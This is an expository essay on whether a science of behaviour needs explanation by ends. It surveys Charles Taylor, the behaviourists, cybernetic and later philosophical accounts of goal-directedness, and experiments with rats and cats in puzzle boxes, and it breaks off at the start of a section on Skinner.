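# Purpose in the Science of Behaviour: Whether Psychology Can Do Without Ends, and How Behaviour Must Be Classified Before Its Laws Can Be Tested

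## Laws, kinds of behaviour, and the dispute over purpose

Teleology is explanation by ends. We explain an event teleologically when we say that it happened for the sake of its result, as in "she ran to catch the bus" or "the dog is scratching at the door to get out". Physicists stopped explaining falling stones and planets this way centuries ago. For much of the twentieth century, psychologists and philosophers argued over whether a science of behaviour should stop too, at least in stating its laws.

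Part of that argument is about how to classify behaviour. A law of behaviour relates one kind of event to another, so nobody can test it without first deciding which events belong to each kind. In *The Explanation of Behaviour* (1964), the Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor argued that psychologists may have to decide this by looking at the ends behaviour serves. The psychologists he was criticising hoped to decide it by physical description alone.

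### One rat, one lever

A hungry rat is in a box with a lever that releases a food pellet whenever the lever goes down. The rat sometimes presses the lever with its paw, sometimes with its nose, and occasionally by backing into it with its rump. A psychologist proposes the law that pressing becomes more frequent when food follows it.

Suppose (the figures are invented) that the rat makes ten paw presses, six nose presses and four rump presses in the first hour, and thirty-six, three and one in the second. If we count all of these as one response, the total rises from twenty to forty and the law holds. If we count them as three responses, food followed all three but only the paw press became more frequent, so the law holds for one response and fails for two. A defender of the three-way count could save the law by adding that the paw press crowded out the others. That may well be true, but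 it is a further claim that needs its own test.

The example separates two parts of a theory. The classificatory system determines which events count as the same kind. The lawlike statements are general claims about how those kinds are related, and are meant to hold for new cases as well as observed ones. "Paw, nose and rump presses are one response" belongs to the classificatory system, while "Pressing, when food follows it, raises the rate of pressing" is a lawlike statement. More data will not help a psychologist who has the lawlike statement but no classificatory system, because they do not yet know what to count. The psychologist also needs a rule that covers new events, such as the rat sitting on the lever or dragging its tail across it on the third day.

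Psychologists have to classify behaviour in some way before they can count instances of it, but the choice of classification is not a matter of taste. They can classify behaviour badly, and one sign of this is that no laws hold for the resulting kinds.

Real laws have the same two parts. Edward Thorndike, who timed cats as they learned to escape from puzzle boxes, published his Law of Effect in 1911; the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Behaviorism* gives it in full. Roughly, when an animal makes several responses to the same situation, those closely followed by satisfaction become more firmly connected with the situation and more likely to recur, other things being equal. The law describes what happens to responses, but it doesn't specify when two movements count as the same response or two occasions as the same situation. Anyone who wants to apply it has to settle those questions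 separately.

Behaviourists did not always notice that they were classifying behaviour. In *Psychological Behaviorism, Explanation and Action*, Ayers (1984) reports the psychologist Sigmund Koch's complaint that his colleagues never made clear what they meant by "stimulus" and "response". Sometimes they used the words in a strictly physical sense. At other times they used "response" to mean a whole piece of behaviour. In a Skinner box, the standard lever apparatus, the response was a bar press, and the experimenter mostly ignored the particular movements used to press the bar.

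### Movement, achievement, action

Koch's complaint runs together several ways of describing what an animal does, and it helps to pull them apart on the same rat.

When a rat presses a lever, we can describe its behaviour as a movement, an achievement or an action. A description of the movement covers only how the body moves, such as the right forepaw coming down and the shoulder dropping, and leaves out the results. A description of the achievement gives the result, that the lever goes down, however the body moved. A description of the action gives the rat's end in pressing the lever, which is to get food.

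These descriptions can vary independently. If the experimenter jams the lever, the rat can make exactly the same movement with its paw and achieve nothing. Pressing the lever with a paw and pressing it with the nose are different movements but the same achievement. A rat that stumbles against the lever while grooming achieves the same thing as a rat that presses it for food, but it has not done the same action. If the box also has a chain that releases pellets, pulling the chain and pressing the lever are different achievements, but they may be the same action, since the rat may do either for the same end.

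Whether the rat made one response or three therefore depends on how we classify responses. If we classify them by movement, there are at least three, and strictly many more, because no two strokes of a paw are quite alike. If we classify them by achievement, there is one. If we classify them by action, the number depends on what the rat was trying to do, which a counter wired to the lever does not record.

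Achievements are a somewhat awkward middle case between the other two. They extend beyond the animal's body but need not involve an end, since a brick that falls on the lever also depresses it. A psychologist who counts lever depressions is therefore still giving a physical description, but of the apparatus rather than the animal.

Ordinary language leans heavily on achievements. Place (1973), in *Mentalism and the Explanation of Behaviour*, makes the point with an example from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. A man is pumping water into the cistern of a house, and somebody else has poisoned the water. One can describe him as moving his arm up and down, as working the pump handle, as filling the cistern, as poisoning the water supply or as killing the people who live there. Apart from the arm movement, each of these picks out an effect, and each is true of him whether or not he intended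 that effect. If he knows nothing of the poison, "killing the household" gives an achievement of his and no end that he has. (Place himself uses "action" for anything an agent brings about, so that on his usage a stone acts when it breaks a pane of glass. Writers in this dispute do not share a vocabulary, and the same word can hide a real difference.)

The psychologist Edward Tolman distinguished "molar" behaviour, such as kicking a ball, from "molecular" behaviour, such as flexing particular leg muscles. He held that psychologists should study molar behaviour because molecular behaviour was too far from what they could perceive and wanted to explain. His distinction leaves open whether a kick is defined by what happens to the ball or by what the kicker is after, which matters a good deal for whether psychology can do without ends.

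### Why behaviourists wanted laws without ends

Behaviourism was a movement in psychology, and later in philosophy, whose members took outward behaviour as their subject and set inner experience aside. John B. Watson launched it with a manifesto in 1913, in reaction to the failure of an earlier approach. Psychologists in the tradition of Wilhelm Wundt had trained observers to report on their own conscious experience, hoping to break it down into elements as chemists break down compounds, but different laboratories could not reproduce one another's results. They notoriously disagreed about whether people have thoughts without images, and saw no way to settle the question.

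Animal researchers were doing much better. Ivan Pavlov rang a bell as he fed his dogs, and after enough pairings the dogs salivated at the bell alone. Anyone in the room could check each part of the experiment, and most of it could be measured. Watson, who had trained in animal research, proposed to study people in the same way.

His proposal contained two demands, which the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes. Methodological behaviourism requires psychologists to base their science on publicly observable data. Scientific or radical behaviourism requires the laws of psychology to relate observables such as stimuli and responses, and to leave out intention, memory, motivation and the like. Nearly all experimental psychologists now accept the demand about data, but the demand about laws has lost most of its support. A psychologist could accept the restriction on data and still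 include ends in the laws, provided that observation can show whether such laws are true, as Taylor thought it could.

Skinner had a positive reason for keeping ends out of the laws of behaviour. He held that an animal's history explains the behaviour that people attribute to its goals. The rat presses because food followed its earlier presses, and the food still to come plays no part. He compared this with natural selection, in which selection among random variations explains features that look designed for the future. If he is right, a law that mentions the rat's past gains nothing from also mentioning its end.

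In a passage Ayers quotes, Taylor attributed a more philosophical argument to the behaviourists. It holds that every cause is a prior event that produces its effect, so a purpose that explains behaviour would have to be such an event. Since nobody observes it, it must be a hidden cause that somehow interacts with the visible ones. No experiment could test that hypothesis, so scientists should drop it. Taylor thought this argument rested on an illusion, because a person who explains behaviour by its end is not proposing an additional hidden cause. His reconstruction is an opponent's and calls for some caution, but it fits the behaviourists' declared hope of a psychology modelled on the natural sciences, with laws valued for prediction and control.

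Behaviourists never agreed on this point. Tolman called his own version "purposive behaviourism" and held that rats have something like a map of their surroundings. Clark Hull, his great rival, put internal states such as drive and habit strength between the stimulus and the response, and tried to turn his theory into a deductive system of postulates. Skinner thought neither approach was useful. Hull's programme is a good example of what philosophers in this debate call a mechanistic psychology, one whose basic laws may refer to physical stimuli, movements and internal states, but not to ends.

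Critics of behaviourism rarely disputed its results. Ayers, who defends the behaviourists in part, notes that the philosophers he surveys accept the data and largely accept the methods. They object that the behaviourists did not explain action. A critic could agree that the rat's presses went from twenty to forty and still deny that anyone had explained the increase.

### What Taylor set out to do

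Taylor published *The Explanation of Behaviour* in his early thirties, before his books on the modern self and on secularism, and much of it is about rats. It attacks the stimulus-response psychology that descended from Pavlov, along with the broader thesis behind it. Ayers quotes Taylor's statement of that thesis, which holds that the behaviour of living things does not differ in principle from any other process in nature, and that laws relating physical events will account for both.

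He thought the dispute over this thesis had gone on so long partly because neither side was clear about what it means to call behaviour purposive, which he considered the same as being unclear about what evidence would settle it. He planned the book around this diagnosis.

The opening part, "Explanation by Purpose", deals with the concepts. Taylor explains what a purposive explanation is and how it applies to action and desire. Under a teleological law, a system does something because its situation requires that act for a certain end. He then turns to intentionality, which concerns how things seem to the agent, who may be wrong about them. One chapter covers the "data language", the vocabulary in which scientists in a field may report what they observe, and in the last he considers how anyone could verify the claims at issue.

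The other part, "Theory and Fact", examines the clarified question in light of laboratory experiments on what determines learning, what an animal learns, how it finds its way about, and what gives its behaviour a direction. Taylor gave 175 pages to these experiments and 115 to the concepts. The concluding chapter is six pages long.

Reviewers found the experimental chapters hard to judge. Sedgwick (1966), in *Behaviour and Action*, described much of the criticism as close in-fighting. He could not tell whether the psychologists Taylor criticised had a good reply, since behaviourists tended to add corollaries to their theories whenever a special case made trouble. He also complained that Taylor had hardly dealt with the goal-directed machines that engineers were already building.

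Taylor argued that the mechanistic theories of his day failed to account for the behaviour they were meant to explain, but he did not infer from this that behaviour is fundamentally purposive. He held that the choice between mechanism and teleology was empirical and that the evidence did not yet settle it. This conclusion is milder than the description given by the publisher of the current edition, who calls the book a devastating criticism of behaviourism. In *The Problem of Verification*, the chapter that closes the conceptual part, Taylor added that the issue can be decided conclusively in only one direction. He presumably meant in favour of mechanism, because a mechanistic theory that worked would end the dispute, whereas someone could always try another after any number had failed.

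### Three answers

The replies to the question fall, with some untidiness at the edges, into three groups.

One view is that psychologists can classify stimuli and responses by physical description alone, whether of the body or of the apparatus, and can state all their basic laws in those terms.

A different answer is that the basic laws of behaviour must refer to ends. People who hold this view accept that a purposive law may rest on a deeper law, but they expect the deepest laws to be purposive too. Taylor thought the evidence might yet support this view.

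The remaining answer is that psychologists need ends to classify behaviour, even though a mechanism underlies all of it. Bennett (1983) gives a version of this answer in *Cognitive ethology*, building on Taylor's account of teleology. On this version, a generalisation about ends is worth using if it captures a class of events that no single mechanistic generalisation covers, even when each event in the class has its own mechanical explanation.

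Taylor had allowed for a similar possibility, a "centralist" theory whose laws would link environment and behaviour through states of the organism. These laws would resemble purposive laws in form but would not refer to any purpose.

How much the answers differ depends on how much a mechanism is expected to explain. In *The Conceivability of Mechanism*, the philosopher Norman Malcolm took the word to mean a neurophysiological theory that could explain and predict every movement of the human body, except those with outside causes. Because such a theory is about movements, someone could accept all of it and still ask which movements make up one response. But the physiologist Denis Noble, an early critic of Taylor, doubted that purposive laws could be basic if such a theory were true.

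## What makes a law teleological

In a teleological law, as Charles Taylor defines it, behaviour depends on what the state of the system and its environment makes necessary for some end. Whether a law is teleological therefore depends on which feature of a situation it mentions. "The rat presses the lever when the light is on" is not teleological, because it relates pressing to a stimulus. "The rat presses the lever when it has to press the lever to get food" is teleological, because its condition is a relation between the press and the food.

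If the light comes on only when the lever works, both laws can fit every recorded press. To tell them apart, the experimenter can leave the light on, disconnect the lever and have a chain deliver the food instead. The rat will keep pressing if the light governs pressing, but if the food law is right, it will switch to pulling the chain, at least once it has learned of the change.

### A fact about the present

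Taylor's definition does not refer to hidden events of the kind the behaviourists objected to. Whether a rat must press the lever to get food depends on the lever, the wire and the hopper, and the experimenter can check this before the rat moves. Taylor also did not think that purposes fill a gap in the physiology. In *Kathy Wilkes, Teleology, and the Explanation of Behaviour*, Noble (2022) recalls that Taylor, replying to him, conceded that there could be no such gap.

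An older worry is that the pellet arrives after the press, and causes do not come after their effects. In 1926 the philosopher C. J. Ducasse put this worry in logical form in *Explanation, Mechanism, and Teleology*. He held that to explain a fact X, we must cite something sufficient for it under a known law of the form "if W, then X". Many supposed purposes rest on laws of the form "only if X, then Y". A plant will live only if it has moisture, but this doesn't explain why it has moisture, and its future survival cannot have supplied any. Ducasse thought we are then tempted to conclude that some intelligence must have wanted the plant to live.

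Taylor's laws avoid this mistake, even though they rely on the fact that the rat will eat only if it presses. They make that fact the condition of an ordinary "if" law: if the rat will eat only by pressing, it presses. The condition already holds before the rat presses, just as a key fits a lock whether or not anyone turns it. The pellet does not cause the press, so the law still holds if the hopper jams a moment later and the pellet never comes.

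Ducasse would still have objected that the link between act and result need not be real. He accepted that an act is purposive when the agent desires a result, believes the act will lead to it, and acts because of that desire and belief together. On this view, the explanation requires only that the agent believe in the link. Jonathan Bennett met much the same difficulty when he tried to state Taylor's idea exactly.

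### Bennett's version, step by step

Bennett begins with what he calls an instrumental property. An animal has one when it is built and situated so that, if it soon does *a*, it will reach G shortly afterwards. He calls such an animal *a*/G. If G is eating, a hungry rat beside a working lever is press/eat. A rat that can get food by pulling a chain is pull/eat, and one that can get it by climbing to a shelf is climb/eat.

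Having such a property does not give an animal a goal. A rat at the edge of a table is step/fall, and nobody concludes that it is trying to fall. For eating to be a goal of the rat, a reliable generalisation must hold:

*For any a, whenever the animal is a/G, it does a, if a is within its physical competence.*

The words "for any *a*" matter most here. The rat has to press in one box, pull in another and climb in a third. The movements themselves have little in common, but the law groups them by what they lead to. Anyone who adopts the law therefore also adopts this way of classifying behaviour.

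Taylor's formula requires that the act be necessary for reaching the end, while Bennett's requires that it be sufficient. Suppose the rat can reach its end by either pressing the lever or pulling the chain. Neither act is necessary and each is sufficient, so on a strict reading Taylor's law predicts neither and Bennett's predicts both. Either version needs a further rule for choosing among means, perhaps one about effort. Bennett says he is leaving out complications, and this one looks fixable.

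He considers a different problem, which makes the law false of every actual animal. For any animal and any goal, he says, he can set up a situation in which the animal gets the goal if and only if it lies down and stands up three times in quick succession. The rat can do this easily, and doing it would bring food, so by the law it should. It won't, and its failure is no evidence that it isn't seeking food.

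The trouble is that the rat has no information about the arrangement. Bennett therefore changes the condition:

*If the animal has the information that it is a/G, it does a.*

He calls having this information "registering" it. Suppose the experimenter now trains the rat, feeding it first for lying down, then for lying down and standing up, and so on until it has to do both three times. Once the rat registers what brings food, the repaired law leads us to expect the whole routine, which it gave us no reason to expect before the training.

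Bennett treats belief as a kind of registration that differs from simpler kinds in degree. He admits that he probably drew the line between them in the wrong place, but thinks the line matters much less than the structure of the theory.

The experimenter could check Taylor's original condition by inspecting the box, but the repaired condition also requires her to find out what the rat has registered. If her only evidence is whether the rat performs, no result could refute the law, so she needs separate evidence, such as what the rat has seen and what happened to it on earlier trials.

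Bennett speaks of a fact registering on an animal, which suggests that an animal can register only what is true. This raises a question about mistakes. Suppose the experimenter disconnects the lever overnight. In the morning the rat is no longer press/eat, but it presses anyway. The repaired law covers that press only if an animal can register something false, as a person can believe something false.

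### Purpose as feedback

The best-known rival account came out of military engineering two decades before Taylor's book. Pickering explains in *The Birth of Cybernetics* that the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow had been trying to build an anti-aircraft predictor, which would use tracking data to forecast where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. They wrote up the wider idea with the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth.

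Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, defined behaviour as any change of a thing with respect to its surroundings, and then divided it step by step:

- Behaviour is active if the thing itself supplies the energy for it. It is passive if the energy comes from outside, as when somebody throws a stone.
- Active behaviour is purposeful if we may interpret it as directed to a final condition, in which the thing reaches a definite correlation with another object or event. Otherwise it is random.
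- Purposeful behaviour involves feedback if signals from the goal modify it along the way.
- Feedback behaviour is predictive if the thing heads for where its target is going to be. A cat does this with a running mouse, while an amoeba merely follows the source that attracts it.

Predictive behaviour can be of higher orders. The cat predicts one path, but a person who throws a stone at a moving target must predict the paths of both the target and the stone.

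"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" classifies the behaviour of machines and animals in the same way. A clock serves its maker's purpose, but its running is not purposeful because it moves towards no particular final condition. A target-seeking torpedo is purposeful in its own right. A snake may strike at a frog too fast for its eyes to guide the stroke, and the paper classifies this as purposeful behaviour without feedback.

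Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow call behaviour "teleological" only when it is under negative feedback, meaning that the remaining distance from the goal controls what the thing does next and so corrects its errors. "Purposeful" is therefore the wider term. They blur this distinction by also saying that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require negative feedback, just before they give the example of a snake whose strike is purposeful but gets no feedback from the prey once it has begun.

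The best illustration in "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" is of purposeful movement going wrong. A machine steers towards a moving light, overshoots, turns back too hard and overshoots further, until its swings are so wide that it misses. The paper compares the machine with a patient who has a disease of the cerebellum, at the back of the brain. When he is asked to carry a glass of water to his mouth, his hand swings more and more widely as the glass gets closer, and the water spills. The paper suggests that the cerebellum's main function is to control feedback in purposeful movement. The comparison gave physiologists something definite to investigate, whatever one thinks of purposes in machines.

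Like Taylor after them, the authors rejected the idea that causes can lie in the future. They thought scientists had dropped purpose along with that idea, without noticing that the two could be separated. But feedback is a narrower notion than a teleological law. A frog that jumps, crawls or strikes, depending on which will get it the fly, could satisfy Taylor's definition even if it never corrected a movement after starting it.

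Engineers have used feedback since antiquity. *The Things We Do* traces it to the water clock of Ktesibios and explains it with the modern flush toilet. Ducasse had used nearly the same device, a water tank with a ball float, to make the opposite point. When the water falls, the ball drops and opens the intake pipe, which restores the level. He called this purely mechanical, and said that people describe the restored level as an "end" only because they want it restored.

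### The exchange of 1950

Richard Taylor of Brown University (not to be confused with Charles Taylor) attacked the feedback account in the October 1950 issue of Philosophy of Science. The same issue included a reply from two of the original authors and a rejoinder.

Some of the objections concerned definitions. In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950), Richard Taylor pointed out that if behaviour is any change with respect to surroundings, a perfectly still object "behaves" when other things move around it. He also noted that "correlation" was never defined, and took it to mean that two things stand in some mutual relation. On that reading, almost any process could have a goal, because almost anything that comes to rest stands in some relation to something else.

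He also thought it hard to say what the goal of an inanimate process is without tacitly bringing in human purposes. The torpedo reaches the ship, but it also ends up in pieces on the sea bed, and the only reason the definition gives for calling the ship its goal is that we may "interpret" the behaviour that way.

Rosenblueth and Wiener replied with some irritation that he seemed to object to almost everything in their paper. In a passage quoted in *The Things We Do*, they asked him to consider a car that follows a man along a road to run him down. They thought it made no important difference to the analysis of the car's behaviour whether a person was driving or mechanical sensors and controls were guiding it. An observer who calls the behaviour purposeful when a person is driving should therefore do the same when the car is guided mechanically.

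That argument works against someone who judges purpose by the car's movements alone, which Richard Taylor did not have to do. He could say that we call the car's pursuit purposeful because we assume a driver who wants to hit the man, and that if we found the seat empty we would ask who built the controls. His own view, close to Ducasse's, was that purposive behaviour depends on a desire and a belief. He used "belief" so broadly that a man whose chair collapses under him had believed it would hold, even if he had never thought about the chair.

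Ducasse's version does not rule out the driverless car merely because it is a machine. He said it makes no essential difference whether we describe belief and desire in terms of consciousness or neurons, as long as they are present and cause the act. We would then have to ask whether anything in the car's controls amounts to a belief that the man is ahead and a desire to hit him, and watching the car swerve after him may not be enough to tell.

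### Nagel and Wright

In *The Structure of Science* (1961), the American philosopher of science Ernest Nagel took up the approach of Wiener and his colleagues, but emphasised how the parts of a system compensate for one another. He called a system directively organised with respect to a state G if, within certain limits, a change in one part that would take the system away from G leads to changes in other parts that keep it in G or bring it back. Cold air would lower a person's body temperature, for example, but the blood vessels in the skin narrow and the muscles shiver, which keeps the temperature roughly constant.

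A goal-directed process must also persist despite obstacles. Suppes (2012), in *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures Teleology Revisited*, reports that Nagel excluded the knee-jerk reflex for lack of persistence. If the leg is held down, the body does not try to kick in another way. Grigore (2025) notes that explanations of this "compensatory" kind also cover merely possible obstacles, so a system can qualify by how it would respond if an obstacle arose, even if none does.

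Nagel needed one more condition, because many physical systems return to a resting state after a disturbance. In his 1977 lectures he required the compensating variables to be independent, meaning that no known law of nature determines one from the other. The word "known" makes the classification depend on the state of science, and Nagel accepted this. He had already observed in 1961 that before Newton people regarded falling bodies and rising smoke as goal-directed, and had wondered whether the distinction always has an objective basis. This is awkward for a psychologist who hopes to classify behaviour by its ends, because the classification of falling bodies changed after Newton although they fell in the same way as before.

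Larry Wright's *Teleological Explanations* (1976) started from Charles Taylor's idea. In *Teleology as Higher-Order Causation* (1998), Koons gives the formula that behaviour B occurs for the sake of G if and only if B tends to bring about G and occurs because of that tendency. If pressing occurs for the sake of food, then the causal link between pressing and food is itself among the causes of pressing.

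The philosopher Ruth Millikan objected that a truth about what pressing does now cannot cause a press now. She wanted the formula to say that B occurs because past instances of B tended to bring about G. Koons answered that the general tendency of pressing to bring food belongs to no particular time, and that such facts can be part of causal explanations.

On either wording, Skinner's rat presses for the sake of food, because it presses as a result of the food that pressing has brought it. Skinner put this history in place of ends, but on Wright's analysis it is part of what makes the behaviour goal-directed. *Operant Conditioning and a Paradox of Teleology* similarly argues that Wright's analysis is consistent with the claim that some operant behaviour (behaviour shaped by its consequences) is goal-directed.

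### Four test cases

The table applies the four accounts to two simple physical systems and two kinds of unsuccessful behaviour. It uses Bennett's repaired law in place of Taylor's definition.

| Is it goal-directed? | Bennett | Rosenblueth and colleagues | Nagel | Wright |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | In form, yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, through its design |
| Marble settling in a bowl | No | No | No | No |
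| Search for something that does not exist | Yes, if registration can be false | No | No | Only if such searches tend to succeed |
| Failed attempt | Yes, if registration can be false | Yes | Only within the limits of compensation | Yes |

When a room falls below twenty degrees, the thermostat's metal strip bends, a contact closes and the boiler comes on. The temperature error controls the boiler's output, as the feedback account requires. The boiler compensates for the weather, and no law of nature ties the boiler's state to the weather, so the system also meets Nagel's condition. For Wright, it matters that an engineer arranged the strip this way because closing the contact warms the room. One can also describe the thermostat as registering that it is switch-on/twenty-degrees, but this adds little. The thermostat can only switch the boiler on or off, and Bennett would settle for the rule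 "below twenty degrees the contact closes", which covers every case.

A marble pushed up the side of a bowl rolls back down, overshoots and settles at the bottom. "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943) can exclude this from purposeful behaviour because the marble is passive, since the hand that pushed it supplied the energy. It would have been hard to exclude the marble by feedback alone, because the force on it depends on its distance from the bottom, which looks like control by error. Nagel excludes the marble because of this dependence, since a known law determines the force from the marble's position.

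We can test the marble against Taylor's and Wright's accounts by putting a low ridge between it and the bottom. The marble would now have to roll uphill first to get there, so it stays where it is. It had been following the slope, which happened to lead to the bottom. The case is less clear under Bennett's unrepaired law, because one could say that rolling uphill is not within the marble's physical competence. Requiring registration removes the doubt, since the marble has no information about where any path leads.

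Wright's formula does count as teleological some cases similar to the marble's. Koons gives the example of ice that keeps a rock crevice open and stays there because it does so. Fast water in a channel likewise prevents silt from settling, and runs fast because no silt has settled. The philosopher Andrew Woodfield would exclude both by requiring that the behaviour contribute to something's welfare, since ice and water have none.

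A search is a much harder case. Ducasse's example of a purposive agent was a prospector who digs because he wants gold and believes he will find it. If there is no gold in the hill, no signals from it can guide him, and digging can't bring him closer to it. He persistently works his way around boulders, but these adjustments don't maintain or restore a state of having gold. Wright can reply that digging generally tends to turn up gold, even if it doesn't here. But that reply doesn't work for the alchemists, who spent years looking for the philosopher's stone, because nothing they did tended to produce it.

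To explain what the alchemist is doing, we have to mention how things seem to him. Ducasse used belief for this, and in 1917 Ralph Barton Perry, in *Purpose as Tendency and Adaptation*, used expectation, defining purpose as the determination of an action by its agreement with what the agent expects. Bennett's repaired law also meets this requirement, provided that registration can be mistaken. *Operant Conditioning and a Paradox of Teleology* lends further support, since common-sense judgments about some of the counterexamples in the debate over Wright suggest a close tie between goal-directedness and belief and desire.

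Most of the accounts can explain a failed attempt more easily, because the goal exists and similar attempts often succeed. When the man with cerebellar disease spills his water, feedback is still controlling his hand, and Wright's word "tends" allows for his failure. Nagel's definition, however, covers only disturbances that a system can compensate for. The man cannot compensate for his illness, so on a strict reading he is no longer trying to drink, which is surely wrong.

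Bennett can say that the man wrongly registers that lifting the glass will bring the water to his mouth. But after spilling a few glasses, the man may expect to fail and still try. He would then be acting on the information that lifting the glass might work, whereas Bennett's formula covers only information that an action will work.

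## How behaviourists decided which movements count as the same response

Teleological laws group movements by what they lead to. Behaviourists who wanted laws that didn't refer to ends needed another way to decide whether two movements are the same response. They proposed several between the 1910s and the 1940s, and these give different results even for a rat pressing a lever.

### Muscles and glands

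Watson defined a response physiologically, as the muscular contractions and glandular secretions that follow a stimulus. By this definition, two events are the same response if the same muscles contract and the same glands secrete. He applied the definition even to thought. According to *Psychological Perspectives on Behavior*, a chapter of *The Things We Do*, he held that thinking is silent speech, made up of movements of the larynx too small to notice.

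Like any classification by movement, this rule counts presses with different paws as different responses. Strictly applied, it separates even two presses with the same paw. Watson needed to say how much movements can vary and still count as the same response, which the anatomy of a foreleg does not determine.

Physiology does not settle how finely to describe a movement either. Place points out that we can keep asking how the man at the pump does what he does. In everyday explanations we stop at the movement of his arm, but a physiologist can go on to the muscles and then to the nerves that control them. Two strokes of the pump may match at one of these levels but differ at the next.

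Watson did not keep to his own rule. In *Behaviorism* (1925) his examples of responses include building a skyscraper and writing a book. No set of muscle contractions is common to everyone who writes a book; some authors, for example, dictate.

### Guthrie's movements and the filmed cats

Edwin Guthrie of the University of Washington built his theory around this difficulty. He distinguished movements, which are patterns of muscular contraction, from acts, which are movements grouped by their result. His acts are therefore achievements and need not involve any purpose. Opening a door is an act, and a cat can do it with many movements.

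Guthrie held that animals learn movements. He wrote in 1952 that a movement that has accompanied a combination of stimuli will tend to follow those stimuli when they recur, a principle reproduced in Appalachian State University's *Guthrie's Learning Principle*. The principle does not mention reward, and Guthrie thought one pairing was enough for learning. On his view, acts improve gradually because each one takes many movements in slightly different situations, and the animal has to learn them all. So a psychologist who records only how long a cat takes to escape is measuring an act and misses the movements the cat learned.

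Guthrie and George Horton studied the movements themselves. Their film *Cats in a puzzle box* (Guthrie and Horton, 1938) shows cats in a box with a transparent wall. A cat that pushed against an upright pole opened the door and got food. They watched about eight hundred escapes, and in their 1946 book they published drawings, made from film frames, of each cat's posture at the moment it triggered the release.

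The drawings impressed Lewis (2021), in *Learning Movements by Association without Reinforcement*. They showed that many of a cat's postures on successive escapes were very similar, while different cats had quite different postures. Guthrie and Horton also reported that the cats' behaviour was more uniform in the last few seconds before an escape than it was earlier. They had so little interest in speed that they did not report escape times.

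The uniform endings looked like good evidence for movements as the unit of learning. If a cat had learned only to shift the pole, we might expect it to use a paw on one trial and a shoulder on the next. Guthrie's explanation was that escape takes the cat out of the box, so it cannot attach a new movement to the situation it has just left. On his account, the reward only keeps the last movement from being replaced.

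Lewis pointed out a flaw in this explanation. When the experimenter puts the cat back in the box for the next trial, the cat can overwrite the last movement as easily as any other. He also tested Guthrie's principle in a computer simulation. His model cat wandered over a grid of twenty squares by twenty, stored the last move it had made from each square, and repeated that move when it returned, except that it moved at random 5 per cent of the time. The program included no reward, yet the median number of moves that fifty model cats needed to escape fell from about 19,000 the first time to a few hundred on later escapes.

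Guthrie's principle can therefore produce learning, but in the model it did not produce uniform endings. Lewis took five-move stretches from the last of thirty trials and counted how many earlier trials contained the same stretch. The median was about 13 for the five moves just before escape, and about 17 for a stretch that ended forty moves earlier. This counts against Guthrie's explanation but not against his observations, since a model cat has no body to rub against a pole.

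In *Dr. Guthrie and Felis domesticus* (1979), Bruce Moore and Susan Stuttard explained the stereotyped movement differently, as a greeting. Cats greet people by rubbing with the head or flank, and a cat that can't reach the person will rub something nearby. Guthrie and Horton's cats could see people through the transparent wall. Moore and Stuttard put cats in a similar box and varied whether a person was in view. Rubbing the rod did not get the cats out or fed, but they rubbed it when they could see someone and not when they couldn't.

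Cinema Cats' *Cats in a Puzzle Box (1946)*, a film fan's page, describes a small tabby in the film, called Cat A, who by the fifteenth trial rubs against the pole and gets out. The writer finds it hard to tell whether the cat knows that this opens the door.

Moore and Stuttard undermined the best-known evidence that animals learn particular movements. Cat A's rubs may have been alike because cats greet people in much the same way each time. If so, the similarity of the rubs is not evidence of what the cat learned. The finding does not show that animals never learn movements. It is also a problem for anyone who prefers to classify responses by their results, because a switch on the pole would have recorded every greeting as an escape response.

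### Hull's two vocabularies

Clark Hull stated the strictest official policy in *Principles of Behavior* (1943), where he wrote that an adequate theory even of purposive behaviour should begin with "colorless movement and mere receptor impulses". A "colorless" movement is one described without reference to what it is for. Two events would then be the same response if they were the same motion of the body, much as Watson had said.

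In practice he classified responses by their results, like everyone else. He drew his curve for the growth of habit partly from experiments in which rats pressed a bar for food and then kept pressing it for a while after the food stopped. The experimenters counted how often each rat pressed the bar, regardless of which limb or muscles it used.

Hull saw that a theory of colourless movements has to explain why an animal swaps one movement for another that leads to the same place. He proposed that alternative routes to a goal form a "habit family". In his account, a hungry rat begins to chew and salivate slightly before it reaches the food, and feels itself doing so. Because this sensation accompanies every route to food, all the routes become connected with it, and the rat can switch from one to another. Hull was trying to reproduce the grouping that a teleological law provides, using only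 movements and sensations.

The proposal is ingenious, but its weak point is the evidence for the sensation. If psychologists infer the chewing from the rat's switch of routes, they are still using the switch to decide which movements belong together. In his 1954 critique *Burrhus F. Skinner*, the psychologist William Verplanck noticed a similar practice in Guthrie, whose "movement-produced stimuli" he called purely hypothetical events inferred from behaviour.

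### Tolman's getting to and getting from

Tolman thought that psychologists should openly define behaviour by its goals. In 1932 he gave the examples of a rat running a maze, a cat getting out of a puzzle box and a man driving home to dinner. In a passage that *Psychological Perspectives on Behavior* quotes, he admitted ("we blush to confess it") that for the most part he did not know which muscles were involved.

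His rule was that behaviour always means getting to something or getting away from something. To identify a piece of behaviour, one must first say what that thing is, and then what the animal uses to reach or avoid it. By this rule, pressing a lever with the left paw and pressing it with the nose are the same behaviour. Pressing the lever and pulling the chain have the same goal but use different means, so they are only partly the same.

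Tolman's contrast between kicking a ball and flexing leg muscles left open whether a kick is an action as well as an achievement. It is both, because we identify a kick by the goal it is directed at. Tolman denied that identifying behaviour by its goal went beyond what an observer can see. The observer can watch whether a rat persists until it gets to the food, and whether it gets quicker at finding routes there.

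An observer still has to decide which of the things a rat reaches is its goal. After each press, the rat reaches the tray, the pellet and a corner of the box. Persistence helps identify the goal, because a rat that finds the tray empty goes on searching, but establishing this takes several trials under changed conditions rather than a single press.

Tolman also kept more of the older psychology than his definitions suggest. *Psychological Perspectives on Behavior* argues that he never removed stimulus-response connections from the core of his theory, and that he explained variable behaviour by long chains of these connections inside the animal. But he changed his definition of the response at the end of the chain, which in 1959 he described as a rearrangement of organism and environment rather than a set of muscular contractions.

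### Skinner's orderly classes

In *The Generic Nature of the Concepts of Stimulus and Response* (1935), Skinner gave a procedure for finding out which classes to use, rather than choosing movements or goals in advance as the other proposals did.

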